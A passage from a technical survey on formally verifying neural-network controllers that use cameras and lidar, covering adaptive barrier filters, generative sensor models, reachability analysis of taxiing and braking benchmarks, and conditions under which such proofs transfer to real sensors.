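In the main test, a simulated racing car steered around one obstacle using 1,080 lidar readings. The perception network was trained only on small circular obstacles, but the test used large squares, triangles and stars. The car collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in none with either adaptive filter. With SCOD it reached its goal in 96.1% of runs, while with the ensemble it got stuck in 66.3%. Yun and Azizan also simulated a four-legged robot with a camera in conditions that imitated dense fog, and had a controller deliberately drive it at a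 cube. The robot collided in 97% of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the adaptive filters.

The barrier theorem applies only if the margin is at least as large as the true error on each observation, and it often wasn't. With SCOD, the predicted interval contained the true distance to the obstacle only 20.58% of the time, and the true angle 54.35% of the time. The total margin is only 11% wider than the interval for distance, so the theorem's condition probably failed in most frames. Even the conservative ensemble's interval excluded the true distance about 30% of the time.

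The scores separated unfamiliar scans from familiar ones very well. But they don't determine how wrong the estimate is on an unfamiliar scan, because φ comes from familiar data and the same ratio may not hold elsewhere. The score can also stay low when the estimate is wrong. In the example with the wall, suppose the machine is at x = 0 and a misleading marking puts the estimate at 1 m, while the score stays at 0.1. The rule becomes u ≥ −1 + 0.2, which allows the machine to drive into the wall at 0.8 m/s.

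The calibration removes some evidence of this problem. Before computing φ, Yun and Azizan discard data whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average, because a very low score with an ordinary error produces a huge ratio. When they kept nearly all the data, the SCOD ratio for distance rose from 0.037 to 0.086. The intervals then contained the true distance 57.25% of the time, but the car reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs. The filtering is therefore a choice of how cautious to be, and φ is not the worst case even for the calibration set.

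Yun and Azizan claim only empirical safety assurances, and the collision counts support that claim for the obstacles and fog they tested. The vehicle model may have contributed to this result, because the modeled vehicle stays still at zero speed, so an overcautious filter brings it to a stop. A Segway or an aircraft in flight cannot rely on stopping in this way to stay safe. The filter also uses the relaxed barrier condition, so it could permit an unsafe action even with a valid margin.

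### What engineers must supply

All four designs take the dynamics as known. They differ more in what they require about the surroundings and about perception.

| Design | The machine | The surroundings | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier functions | Dynamics, and a barrier function with its three Lipschitz constants | The safe set | An error bound at every safe state, and a whole state that one observation determines |
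| Chou and colleagues | Dynamics, limits on disturbances and on the starting error, and a contracting controller and observer | Obstacle positions | Exact training labels, and valid error constants throughout the trusted domain |
| *VISION-SLS* | Smooth dynamics, and limits on disturbances and linearisation error | Obstacle positions | An error bound at every state in the tube |
| Yun and Azizan | Dynamics, and a barrier function with its three Lipschitz constants | The radius of a single fixed obstacle | For a guarantee, a score that keeps pace with the error on unfamiliar observations |

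## Replacing the camera with a generative model

The designs above never describe the images. They bound the perception error at sampled states and assume that the bound holds in between. Another approach is to model the sensor itself. Engineers train a network g that draws an image from a state x and a few latents z. They give each latent a range and call the resulting box Z. The unknown set of observations Y(x) then has a definition:

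Y(x) = { g(x, z) : z in Z }

Joining g to the perception map and the controller gives

u = π(p(g(x, z)))

The generator g and the controller together form a single network with a few inputs, and the pixels are the values of one of its inner layers. Verifiers built for state-based controllers can bound this network's output over a box of states and latents. The approach also works for end-to-end controllers, which have no perception error to bound. The proof covers every image that g can generate, so it applies to the real machine only if g can generate the images that the real camera produces.

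### Taxiing with a generated camera

Katz and colleagues applied this approach to the taxiing aircraft, which has two state variables and 8 × 16 greyscale images. They used X-Plane to record images at 10,000 random states along a 200 m stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and heading errors of up to 30°.

Their g is the generator of a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN. It produces an image for a given state. A second network, the discriminator, takes an image with its state and outputs the probability that the image is a real recording. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish recorded images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The two latents, each between −1 and 1, account for what the state leaves out, mainly whether the camera faces a dash or a gap in the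 centreline.

The first generator was convolutional, but most verifiers needed plain layers of weighted sums and ReLUs. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy the first generator's images. They also tried training a small network directly against the discriminator. That network seemed to produce only views between two dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered the dashes.

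The joined network takes d, θ and the two latents as inputs. For each of the 16,384 cells, a branch-and-bound search finds the smallest and largest steering angles over the cell and the whole latent box. Early results showed that the generator produced flawed images near the edge of the latent box, so the researchers cut both ranges to ±0.8. This removes 36% of the box's area and excludes any image that only the removed latents produce.

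They proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The undecided cells on the runway are near its edges, where the nose points outward. They also proved that the aircraft approaches the centreline. From any start on the runway with a heading error under 10°, the reachable set shrinks and stops changing after 16 seconds. The set is then invariant and near the centreline, so this guarantee has no time limit.

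The second property doesn't imply the first, because an aircraft that starts at the edge of the runway pointing outward leaves the runway before it turns back.

### Unrolling several steps into one network

Katz and colleagues' method loses precision in the two ways shown in the earlier interval examples. It combines extreme states with extreme actions that never occur together, and it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues call these the one-step error and the multi-step error, and reduce each in turn.

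To reduce the one-step error, they analysed the network and the dynamics together. They first added the dynamics to the network as a final layer, but the verifier's initial range for the steering angle was so wide that its tangent became infinite. They then switched to star sets, which describe a region using a few variables with linear constraints. Star sets record which states lead to which actions, and a verifier can propagate them exactly through a ReLU network. For one starting cell, the number of cells reached after one step fell from 18 to 13.

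For the multi-step error, they join several turns of the loop before rounding. If N₁(x, z) is the next state, the two-step network is

N₂(x, z₁, z₂) = N₁(N₁(x, z₁), z₂)

and longer versions follow the same pattern. Each added step needs another copy of the generator and the controller and a new set of latents. After two steps from the same cell, the original method marks 55 cells as reachable, the one-step star sets 40 and the unrolled network 25. The final invariant sets have 661, 383 and 240 cells.

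The second benchmark, emergency braking, also has two state variables, distance and speed. The images have 32 × 32 pixels, in greyscale or colour. The controller acts 20 times per second, and a run is safe if the car stops before the distance reaches zero. The grid has 100 × 100 cells and covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. The conditional GAN generates each image from the distance and four latents, each within ±0.01.

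One-step analysis proved no cell safe here. Rounding to whole cells brings the car ever closer to the obstacle, as the earlier example showed, and can also keep it from stopping. Even with no braking command, the modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s², or 0.13 m/s per step. A car at 0.3 m/s, the top of the lowest row of cells, slows to 0.17 m/s after one step, but this is still in the same row, so the analysis rounds it back up to 0.3 m/s. Unless the controller brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the car in the analysis never stops. Over three steps, the car loses at least 0.38 m/s, so it always leaves its row. Cai and colleagues verified 384 cells with two unrolled steps and 2,669 with three. Longer networks took too long to analyse.

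They also made the controller update less often. At 10 updates per second, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, and at 5 per second it fell to 3.5%. In simulation, they found 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells at these rates, so the slower controllers are slightly less safe but much easier to verify. A colour version with attention layers, also at 10 updates per second, had 5,707 verified cells, 3,517 unsafe cells and 7.8% undecided.

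### Continuous time

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the same effect on the taxiing aircraft. Their fixed-rate analysis verified 90% of the cells at 1 update per second, 89% at 2, 76% at 10 and none at 100. They then treated the controller as acting continuously, which removes the update rate from the problem. For each cell, their program does the following:

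1. It simulates short runs from the cell and encloses their start and end points in a region with some margin.
2. It fits a linear law u ≈ a·x + b to the joined network over that region, and records the largest differences above and below the law.
3. It computes every state that the dynamics can reach in a short time if the action may deviate from the law by up to those differences, and lists the cells reached.
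4. If the reachable set leaves the region along the way, it enlarges the region and starts again.

The continuous analysis verified 84% of the cells, more than the fixed-rate analysis did at 10 updates per second. But this result depends on step 2, because the proof requires the network to stay within the recorded differences at every state in the region and for every latent. The researchers checked this condition with two leading verifiers, one of them with a time limit of 12 hours per query. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers could neither confirm nor refute it, so the result there relies on an unproven bound on the network. They confirmed most of the others but found a few counterexamples, which exceeded the allowed range by about 5%. Widening the range by 10% lowered the share of cells verified by the continuous analysis only to 83%.

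### Leaving out the latents

Latent variables also loosen the bounds, because the verifier must allow for every value in Z at every step. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables and trains a network g(x) that produces exactly one image for each state. Such a network is called a world model because it predicts what a system will observe in its environment.

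Their images are larger, 96 × 96 pixels in grey, or 9,216 numbers. The test systems are three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (four state variables), driving an underpowered car up a hill (two) and swinging up a pendulum (two). The controllers are end-to-end. Training penalises a weighted pixel error and also the difference in the controller's action:

loss = pixel error + 0.001 ‖π(g(x)) − π(y)‖²

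The second term ties the model to one controller, so engineers who change the controller may have to retrain the model.

To judge the results, Geng and colleagues simulated 100 runs from each cell with the real images. Among the cells where every run reached its goal, their verifier proved 85% for the cart, 96% for the car and 93% for the pendulum. Verification took 1.5 to 3.5 hours per system on 64 processor cores. With a conditional GAN in place of the world model, the verifier proved 76% for both the cart and the pendulum. For the car, they write that the GAN version accepted no cell, but their reported scores (a recall of 1 and a true negative rate of 0) would mean it accepted every cell.

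The comparison also depends on the size of the latent box. They used the taxi problem's range of ±0.8 for the GAN's latents, whereas Cai and colleagues used ±0.01 for braking. A wider range loosens the bounds, and nothing in the physical world determines which range is right. The three simulators also draw only one image per state, so the latents have no variation to represent. On a road, the same state looks different at noon and at dusk, and a model without latents can cover only one of these views.

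*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, which uses the same kind of model, finds that the image generator and controller together cause 67% to 78% of the remaining over-approximation on average, depending on the system, and the dynamics cause the rest. For large starting boxes, the two networks' share rises to between 83% and 96%.

### Latents that stand for physical conditions

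Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but give them a physical meaning. Their model for the colour braking benchmark has a single latent, the height of the sun, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. The box Z is then a condition an engineer can understand and check, unlike four unnamed numbers within ±0.01. The box is also narrow, because it leaves out rain and fog.

Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames on 240 drives in the simulator CARLA, with one sun height per drive, and used 150 of the drives for training. The simulator supplies the sun's height, so each frame comes with its correct latent, and they can train the model by ordinary regression, without a discriminator. They never tune it to the controller. The model has 28,591 coefficients and takes about 30 seconds to train. The colour GAN from Cai and colleagues has 3.86 million coefficients, and its verification problem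 does not fit in the memory of an H100 data-centre processor.

The state enters at the first layer, and three stages enlarge a 4 × 4 grid of features to 32 × 32. The latent acts only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel h of the features:

h ← (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

The functions γ and β are linear plus a constant. The state therefore determines the layout of the scene, and the sun changes its appearance.

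This design also suits verifiers. Its only unusual operation multiplies a scale a, which depends on z, by a feature b, which depends on x. The verifier bounds this product above and below with planes. For example, if a lies in [0.8, 1.2] and b in [0, 1], then ab is at least the larger of 0.8b and 1.2b + a − 1.2, and at most the smaller of 1.2b and 0.8b + a − 0.8. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, these bounds are 0.4 and 0.6, and the true value is 0.5. The researchers avoided layers that divide by a value computed from the input, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

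During verification, the sun can take any height at each step, so the analysis covers runs with a steady sun as well as runs in which noon turns to dusk within 0.05 seconds. Including the unrealistic runs is safe but makes the bounds looser than they need to be.

### Falsification, then forward, symbolic and backward analysis

The verification procedure starts with cheap tests and saves the expensive analyses for cells that remain open.

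The program first tries to falsify each cell by simulating 5,000 random starts and latents in it and running a further targeted search. It recalculates any collision at higher numerical precision. If this confirms the collision, the program marks the whole cell as falsified, even if other starts in the cell are safe.

Forward analysis then pushes each remaining cell through the image generator, the networks and the dynamics, one step at a time. The cell is verified if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the lines that enclose each ReLU and splits the cell into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 parts, all of which must pass.

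Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues do, so that the correlations between steps survive.

Backward analysis starts from the collision and over-approximates the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the time left. If the box from forward analysis at some intermediate step contains none of these states, the cell is safe. Suppose that after two seconds the car is known to be at least 12 m away and moving at no more than 7 m/s. Even with no braking command, a car 12 m away would have to be moving at 7.7 m/s or more to hit the obstacle in the time left, so the program can stop without following the box to the end of the run.

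### Results over 10,000 braking cells

Akinwande and colleagues ran the procedure only on the braking benchmark. For the grey images, they used the GAN that Cai and colleagues released, so the first two rows compare verification methods on the same system.

| Images and generative model | Method | Verified | Falsified | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
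| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The hours in the first two rows are hard to compare because the hardware used for the 374-hour figure is unknown. The new procedure took under 10 hours on the 2,669 cells that the older method had verified, and about 1,030 hours on the rest.

The outcome in many of these cells depends little on perception. The modelled car slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking command and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. From a speed v it therefore stops within about v²/5.06 metres whatever the network does, and it can't stop in less than about v²/15.86 metres. At 10 m/s these distances are about 20 m and 6 m. Across the whole grid, these formulas imply that about 3,780 cells are safe under any command and about 3,310 contain a start from which even full braking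 fails, leaving about 2,900 in which the network's output matters.

By this count, the earlier method verified fewer cells than a calculation that ignores the camera. The new procedure verified about 2,760 of the 2,900 cells where the network matters and falsified the other 150 or so. The colour result looks weaker because, although it settles 82% of the grid, that could be as little as 37% of the cells where the network matters.

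The researchers credit each verified cell to the analysis that decided it:

| Analysis | Grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2,208 | 305 |
| Forward, with adjusted bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 0 |
| Backward | 3,774 | 4,216 |

Symbolic analysis, the basis of the earlier results, contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why.

The program has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open colour cells. These may take longer than the cells it has finished. On the grey benchmark, the first 80% of the cells took 160 hours and the last 20% took 880. If the colour benchmark follows the same pattern, finishing it will take about 3,600 hours in total.

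The verification may also miss some rounding errors, because the program computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and the researchers don't claim that these bounds account for every such error.

### The cost of attention

The perception network supplied with the colour benchmark uses attention, which computes from the image how strongly each part should influence the others. Verifiers lack efficient bounds for this operation, so the colour result above uses a convolutional network instead. Akinwande and colleagues compared three perception networks, using about 10 GPU-hours for each. They started from a block of 100 cells at distances of 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds of 8.7 to 11.7 m/s, where the braking command decides the outcome.

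| Perception network | Coefficients | Cells verified | GPU-minutes per cell | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 | 0.38 m |
| Released attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 | 0.17 m |

The first two networks are similar in size and accuracy, so attention itself roughly doubles the time per cell. The released network takes about five times as long again. At 58 minutes per cell, the roughly 2,900 cells where the network matters would take about 2,800 GPU-hours, and longer if some are harder than this block.

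## When a proof about the generative model holds for the real camera

These results verify cells only for a loop in which g replaces the camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. Whether the real car also stops depends on how accurate g is, and accuracy can be defined in several ways.

### Looking alike, covering and acting alike

Write u_q(x, ξ) for the command that the controller computes from the real image at state x, and u_g(x, z) for the command it computes from a generated one. A generative model can then be accurate in any of these senses:

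- Likeness: at a typical state, the generated image differs little from the recorded one.
- Coverage: for every x and ξ, some latent z in the box Z gives g(x, z) = q(x, ξ).
- Matching actions: for every x and ξ, some z in Z gives |u_g(x, z) − u_q(x, ξ)| ≤ δ.

Coverage implies matching actions with δ = 0, because identical images lead to identical commands. The converse is false, because a generator could render every sky in the wrong shade and a controller that ignores the sky would still brake as it does on real images.

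Likeness implies neither of the others. Suppose the obstacle in a 32 × 32 grey image fills a patch of 2 × 2 pixels and is darker than the road by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator reproduces everything else perfectly but draws empty road in place of the obstacle, whatever the latents. The root-mean-square pixel error is

√(4 × 0.5² / 1,024) = 0.031

Another common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows and gives 1 for identical images. Of the 676 windows of 7 × 7 pixels that fit in this frame, 64 touch the patch. Even if all 64 scored zero, the average would be 612/676 = 0.91. The best model that Akinwande and colleagues tested on braking images has a pixel error of 0.118 and an SSIM of 0.823, so the generator without an obstacle scores better on both. Yet none of that generator's latents produces the real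 image, and the controller may not brake at all.

The generator from Katz and colleagues that missed the centreline dashes is a milder case. Its images were plausible but did not cover the real ones.

### A condition on the actions

Matching actions is enough to carry a proof over to the real camera, provided that the proof tolerates small errors in the command. The following short argument does not come from the papers discussed here. Suppose a verifier has proved that the loop

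xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, u_g(xₜ, zₜ) + wₜ)

is safe from every start in X₀, for every sequence of latents in Z and every sequence of disturbances with |wₜ| ≤ δ. Suppose also that the actions match to within δ at every state in the verifier's reachable sets. Now follow any run of the real system from X₀:

1. At time t, the real system is at a state xₜ in the verifier's reachable set. This is true at the start.
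2. The camera delivers an image, and the controller computes u_q(xₜ, ξₜ). Some latent zₜ gives a command within δ of it.
3. Let wₜ be the difference, u_q(xₜ, ξₜ) − u_g(xₜ, zₜ). With this latent and this disturbance, the verified loop applies the real command at the real state, so it moves to the real next state.
4. The next state therefore also lies in the reachable set, and the argument repeats.

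Every real run is then a run of the verified loop, so it is safe. Engineers don't need to track separately how the model's errors build up over time, because the argument compares two commands at the same state, not two runs that drift apart. The verifier has already computed the reachable sets, so engineers also know where they have to check the match.

The braking benchmark shows how much δ matters. The car slows at 2.53 + 5.40u m/s² for a braking command u between 0 and 1. At 20 m/s, a constant command of 0.457 gives a deceleration of 5.0 m/s² and a stopping distance of 20²/(2 × 5.0) = 40.0 m. If the real images lower the command by 0.05, the deceleration falls to 4.73 m/s² and the car needs 42.3 m to stop. With the obstacle 41 m away, a proof for δ = 0 succeeds, but the real car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. A proof for δ = 0.05 would fail from this starting point.

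A proof can cover some camera images that the generator doesn't produce, because the verifier overestimates the range of possible outputs. For each cell, Katz and colleagues compute a range of steering angles, and their proof allows every angle in that range, whatever image produced it. Engineers could check a recorded frame without the generator by running the controller on it and seeing whether the angle falls within the range for its cell. An angle outside the range would show that the proof doesn't cover the camera. The check would not work the same way for methods that track which action goes with which state, because they rule out some of the combinations that a simple range includes.

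Katz and colleagues made a looser comparison between real and generated images. The network's estimates of distance and heading had similar noise on both, and simulated runs from nine starting positions looked alike with either kind of image.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, Katz and colleagues take each training image yᵢ, recorded at state xᵢ, and find the closest image that the generator can draw there:

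rᵢ = min over z in Z of ‖yᵢ − g(xᵢ, z)‖

They compute this minimum with a network verifier. Their recall metric is the share of training images for which rᵢ is below a chosen threshold. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since every pixel is a number with many decimal places.

The generator used for the proof had clearly smaller distances than the one that missed the dashes. Its worst case was a frame near the edge of the state space, where it drew the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Cutting the latents to ±0.8 did not significantly lower the recall. The metric therefore detected the failure that mattered here, but it uses the generator's training images, so it gives no direct evidence about new ones.

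A small distance also doesn't guarantee a similar command. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the runway by changing each of the 128 pixels by at most 0.028, a distance of at most 0.028 × √128 = 0.32. They chose those changes to do harm, and a generator's errors may not have the same effect. But a proof has to rule out harmful errors, and showing that the distance is at most 0.32 isn't enough to do that.

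### Measuring likeness

Akinwande and colleagues compared several generative models on recorded frames. The table gives part of their results.

| Images | Model | Coefficients | Pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, grey | GAN copy from Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, grey | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
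| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

On the driving scenes, the GANs reproduced the average brightness but not the structure. The colour comparison favours the world model because it received the correct sun height for each frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. The test frames also came from the same set of recordings as the world model's training frames. Cai and colleagues have not published their training data, so their training scenes may have looked different.

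The taxiing comparison is more convincing because its bias favors the GAN copy instead. The copy learned from a network that had already trained on the test frames, yet it still scored lower.

Even the better taxiing model has a typical error of 0.032 × √128 = 0.36 in the distance used for recall, slightly more than the 0.32 that was enough to take the aircraft off the runway. (This error compares each frame with one fixed choice of latents, so the box may contain a closer image.) Akinwande and colleagues also plotted what the perception networks estimated from each model's images. These estimates are closer to the control action than the images are, but the plots show only the median and the middle half of the results, and the transfer condition concerns the worst frame.

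### Training a model to match actions

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, point out that a generated image can look right but misplace an object slightly and cause a very different action. Their training loss includes an action term to guard against this. Two models in their comparison for the car on the hill show why it is needed. One had an image error of 0.0023 and an action error of 0.248, while the other had a slightly higher image error of 0.0029 but an action error of only 0.018.

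Training makes the mismatch small on average but does not bound it. If the action error is 1 at 2% of states and 0 elsewhere, the average is only 0.02, but the δ in the transfer condition would have to be 1. Geng and colleagues state in the latest version of their work that their certificates hold only for the loop with the world model, and they leave the transfer to the real system for later.

Earlier versions did try to carry the proof over from generated images to the simulator's images. The researchers ran each system from sample starts, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs for each start. They used conformal prediction to turn these distances into a bound that should hold for 95% of new starts, and enlarged the verifier's final set by this bound before checking it against the goal.

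| System | Bound with a GAN | Bound with the world model | Successful cells proved, no allowance | Successful cells proved, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car on a hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

Without the action term in training, the world model's bounds were 0.111, 0.029 and 0.054. The term therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the GAN came from other differences between the models.

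Geng and colleagues attribute the drop for the cart to its sensitivity to small errors. The way they apply the bound probably contributes, because it limits the sum of the deviations in all the state variables, but they allow for the whole amount in each one. The goal allows the pole to lean by 12°, or 0.21 radians, so an allowance of 0.093 takes up almost half of that. For the pendulum, the allowance takes up a third.

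The 95% also applies to starts drawn from the whole starting set, not to each cell separately. The exceptions could completely fill 180 of the 3,600 cells in the cart's starting set, so the bound could never hold in some verified cells.

### Latents that change at every step

The transfer argument uses a new latent at each step, so the proof about the generative model must hold when the latents change freely between steps. The taxiing proof must cover this case anyway, because dashes and gaps in the centreline alternate as the aircraft rolls.

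The height of the sun, by contrast, barely changes during a 12-second run. Holding it constant in the braking proof would tighten the bounds, but a single latent would then have to match the real actions through the whole run, which is a stricter condition on the model.

Letting the latents vary during a run can make the proof more conservative, by an amount that depends on the controller. If the same sun height produces the weakest braking at every distance, the worst run has a constant sun, so letting the sun height vary doesn't make the worst case any worse. The effect is larger when the controller overcorrects. In the earlier one-variable system with k = 1.5, alternating errors can displace the state three times as far as a steady error of the same size. If the lighting causes the errors, a proof with free latents has to allow for this larger displacement, even though constant lighting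 can't produce it.

Choosing the latents independently at each step makes a proof more conservative, but it can make random testing less conservative. A four-second stop takes 80 steps. If a test draws a new sun height between 0° and 90° at each step, the chance that the sun stays below 10° throughout is (1/9)⁸⁰. The test would almost never include a whole stop at dusk, although such stops are ordinary on a road. Errors from different sun heights would also tend to cancel out. Random testing should therefore include runs in which the conditions stay fixed.

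### Simulated frames

The "real" images in all these measurements come from simulators, so the gap between the simulator and a physical camera adds to the one measured. If commands from physical-camera and simulated images differ by at most δ₁, and commands from simulated and generated images by at most δ₂, the proof must tolerate a difference of δ₁ + δ₂. The measurements provide no information about δ₁. With δ₁ = 0.10 and δ₂ = 0.05, the deceleration in the braking example falls to 4.19 m/s², and the car needs 47.7 m to stop.

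Akinwande and colleagues cite robot research in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real world. This supports using such models to look for failures. A proof needs the reverse, that every failure of the real machine also appears in the model, and this would not hold for a generator that leaves out the obstacle.

### Charging the model's error to the guarantee

Another option is to estimate how far the generative model is from reality and weaken the guarantee accordingly. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vehicle that must avoid other moving agents. The model's outputs are errors in predictions of where those agents will go, and the work uses no camera images.

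The planner predicts the agents' positions and draws a safety region around each prediction. Conformal prediction uses a sample of past prediction errors to size these regions so that the agents stay inside them with a chosen probability, here 90%. The sample is no longer reliable when the agents start to behave differently. Rahaman and colleagues therefore describe the environment by a number that the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps, to generate prediction errors for any value of that number. The vehicle measures the number, generates new errors and uses them to compute a new bound c.

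The generated errors may differ from the real ones, so the planner adds a margin:

bound = c + Δ(r)

Here r is a limit on the statistical distance between the generated and the real errors. The experiments use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is at most r if one can pair the generated errors with the real ones, in the right proportions, so that no pair differs by more than r. The bound then needs to grow by at most r. If c is 0.3 m and r is 0.1 m, the safety region has a radius of 0.4 m. The theorem guarantees that the vehicle avoids collisions with at least the chosen probability, provided r is valid and the planner finds a feasible plan at every step.

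Rahaman and colleagues write that nobody can know r without prior knowledge of the new environment, and they suggest several ways to estimate it. With some recorded runs from the new environment, one can estimate the distance directly. A formula gives a limit on the distance, based on how well the diffusion model removes noise from held-out data and on constants that describe how smooth the process is. Without any data from the new environment, they pool data from the most similar known ones.

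The formula limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, but their experiments use the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared difference between pairs, so limiting it does not limit the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If one pair in a hundred differs by 1 and the others agree, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 1.

They tested the planner in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents. Across ten environments, the agents' goals moved farther from the original ones. They trained the diffusion model on five of these environments and used the agents' average sideways speed as the observable number. Planning once at the start with a bound from the original environment led to frequent collisions. Using generated errors without a margin still led to some. With either estimate of r, the regions reached the 90% target in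 all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when the regions were too small, so collision counts with replanning are weaker evidence for the margin than counts without replanning.

The five unseen environments lay between or next to environments in the training data, where pooling similar data should work best. A camera version of the method could generate differences between u_g and u_q instead of prediction errors, but it would need an observable number that captures what changed in the images. A new traffic density can be placed on a scale near other densities, but the data may contain nothing similar to the repainted centreline from the earlier example. A vehicle that measures only the light level would keep using the old value of r after the repainting.

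## Known environments: computing lidar scans from a map

Engineers train a generative sensor model on recordings, so they always have to ask how much it differs from the real sensor. For a lidar in a building, they can often use trigonometry to compute the scan at any position from a floor plan instead. This requires the known-environment assumption, that the geometry and appearance of the surroundings are given. The conditions ξ are then known, so the proof can use the formula for q(x, ξ) directly, and the set Y(x) contains only one scan.

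For a lidar, the assumption has three parts. The geometry must match the map. Surfaces must behave as modelled, which usually means that each beam returns from the first surface it hits. And nothing outside the model may move, which rules out pedestrians and doors opened since the survey. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the floor plan of a corridor may be accurate, but a polished metal door may reflect beams in a way the model doesn't predict.

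### One ray in a corridor

Suppose a car is d = 0.75 m from the right-hand wall of a straight corridor. One ray points forward and to the right, at an angle φ to the corridor. This angle combines the car's heading with the ray's fixed direction on the sensor. The ray meets the wall after a distance of

y = d / sin φ

which is 1.5 m at φ = 30°. If the heading is uncertain by 1° either way, the reading lies between 1.46 and 1.55 m. A ray at 10° is much more sensitive, and the same uncertainty spreads its reading from 3.93 to 4.79 m. Rays that run almost parallel to a wall therefore loosen the bounds in a reachability analysis.

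Now let the right-hand wall end at a corner, a distance L ahead of the car, where a second corridor 1.5 m wide leads off to the right. The 30° ray meets the line of the wall 1.30 m ahead. If L is more than 1.30 m, the ray still hits the wall and reads 1.5 m. If L is less, the ray passes the corner and crosses to the far wall of the second corridor, and the formula becomes

y = (L + 1.5) / cos φ

At L = 1.2 m this gives 3.12 m. Each ray returns the distance to the first wall it hits, or the sensor's maximum range if it hits none within that range. Which wall it hits first depends on the car's position, so the formula changes from region to region. The reading also jumps where the formula changes, as it did at the wall's end in the discussion of smoothness. A verifier given only that L is between 1.2 and 1.4 m has to account for both formulas, and other rays may switch walls within the same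 interval.

### Dividing the floor into regions

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) work out in advance where every switch happens. Their robot has linear dynamics and moves on a flat floor among straight-sided obstacles. Its controller is an end-to-end ReLU network that takes the scan as input. The lidar sends out N lasers, evenly spaced around a full circle, and its heading stays fixed, as it would on a drone that moves sideways without turning.

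Because the robot's heading is fixed, φ stays at 30° in the corridor. Sin φ is therefore 0.5 and the reading is 2d, which is linear in the robot's position. If the robot could turn, sin φ would also vary and the reading would no longer be linear.

The method finds the regions by drawing a line from each obstacle corner, backwards along each laser's direction, until the line meets an obstacle. From any point on that line, the laser points exactly at the corner, and on either side of the line it may hit different faces. The lines divide the floor into regions. Within each region, each laser always hits the same known face, so the whole scan is a linear function of position plus a constant.

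The next step is a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many cells that allows every move the real loop can make:

1. Combine each region with small boxes of values for the remaining state variables, such as speed. Each combination is a cell.
2. For every pair of cells, ask whether some state in the first can move to the second in one time step. If so, draw an arrow.
3. Mark the cells that contain obstacles as unsafe and pass the marks back along the arrows, as on the taxiing grid, until nothing changes.

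The unmarked cells are safe starts with no time limit. (The definition of safety checks the robot's position only at the time steps, so a fast robot could in principle pass through a thin wall between two of them.)

The neural network in item 2 is the hard part. A solver picks an on-off pattern for the neurons, which turns the whole loop into linear equations. It then checks by convex optimisation whether any state fits that pattern. If none does, it extracts a small set of conflicting constraints and rules out every other pattern with the same conflict. This eliminates many patterns. In one region, a network with 32 neurons could produce only 11 of the 4.3 billion on-off patterns.

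Dividing the floor is fast. For a floor plan with 12 corners, the results were:

| Lasers | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 s |
| 38 | 2,418 | 0.5 s |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8 s |
| 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

Sun and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but in their figures the number of regions grows with the square of the number of lasers. Increasing the lasers from 120 to 298, a factor of 2.5, multiplies the number of regions by 6.1.

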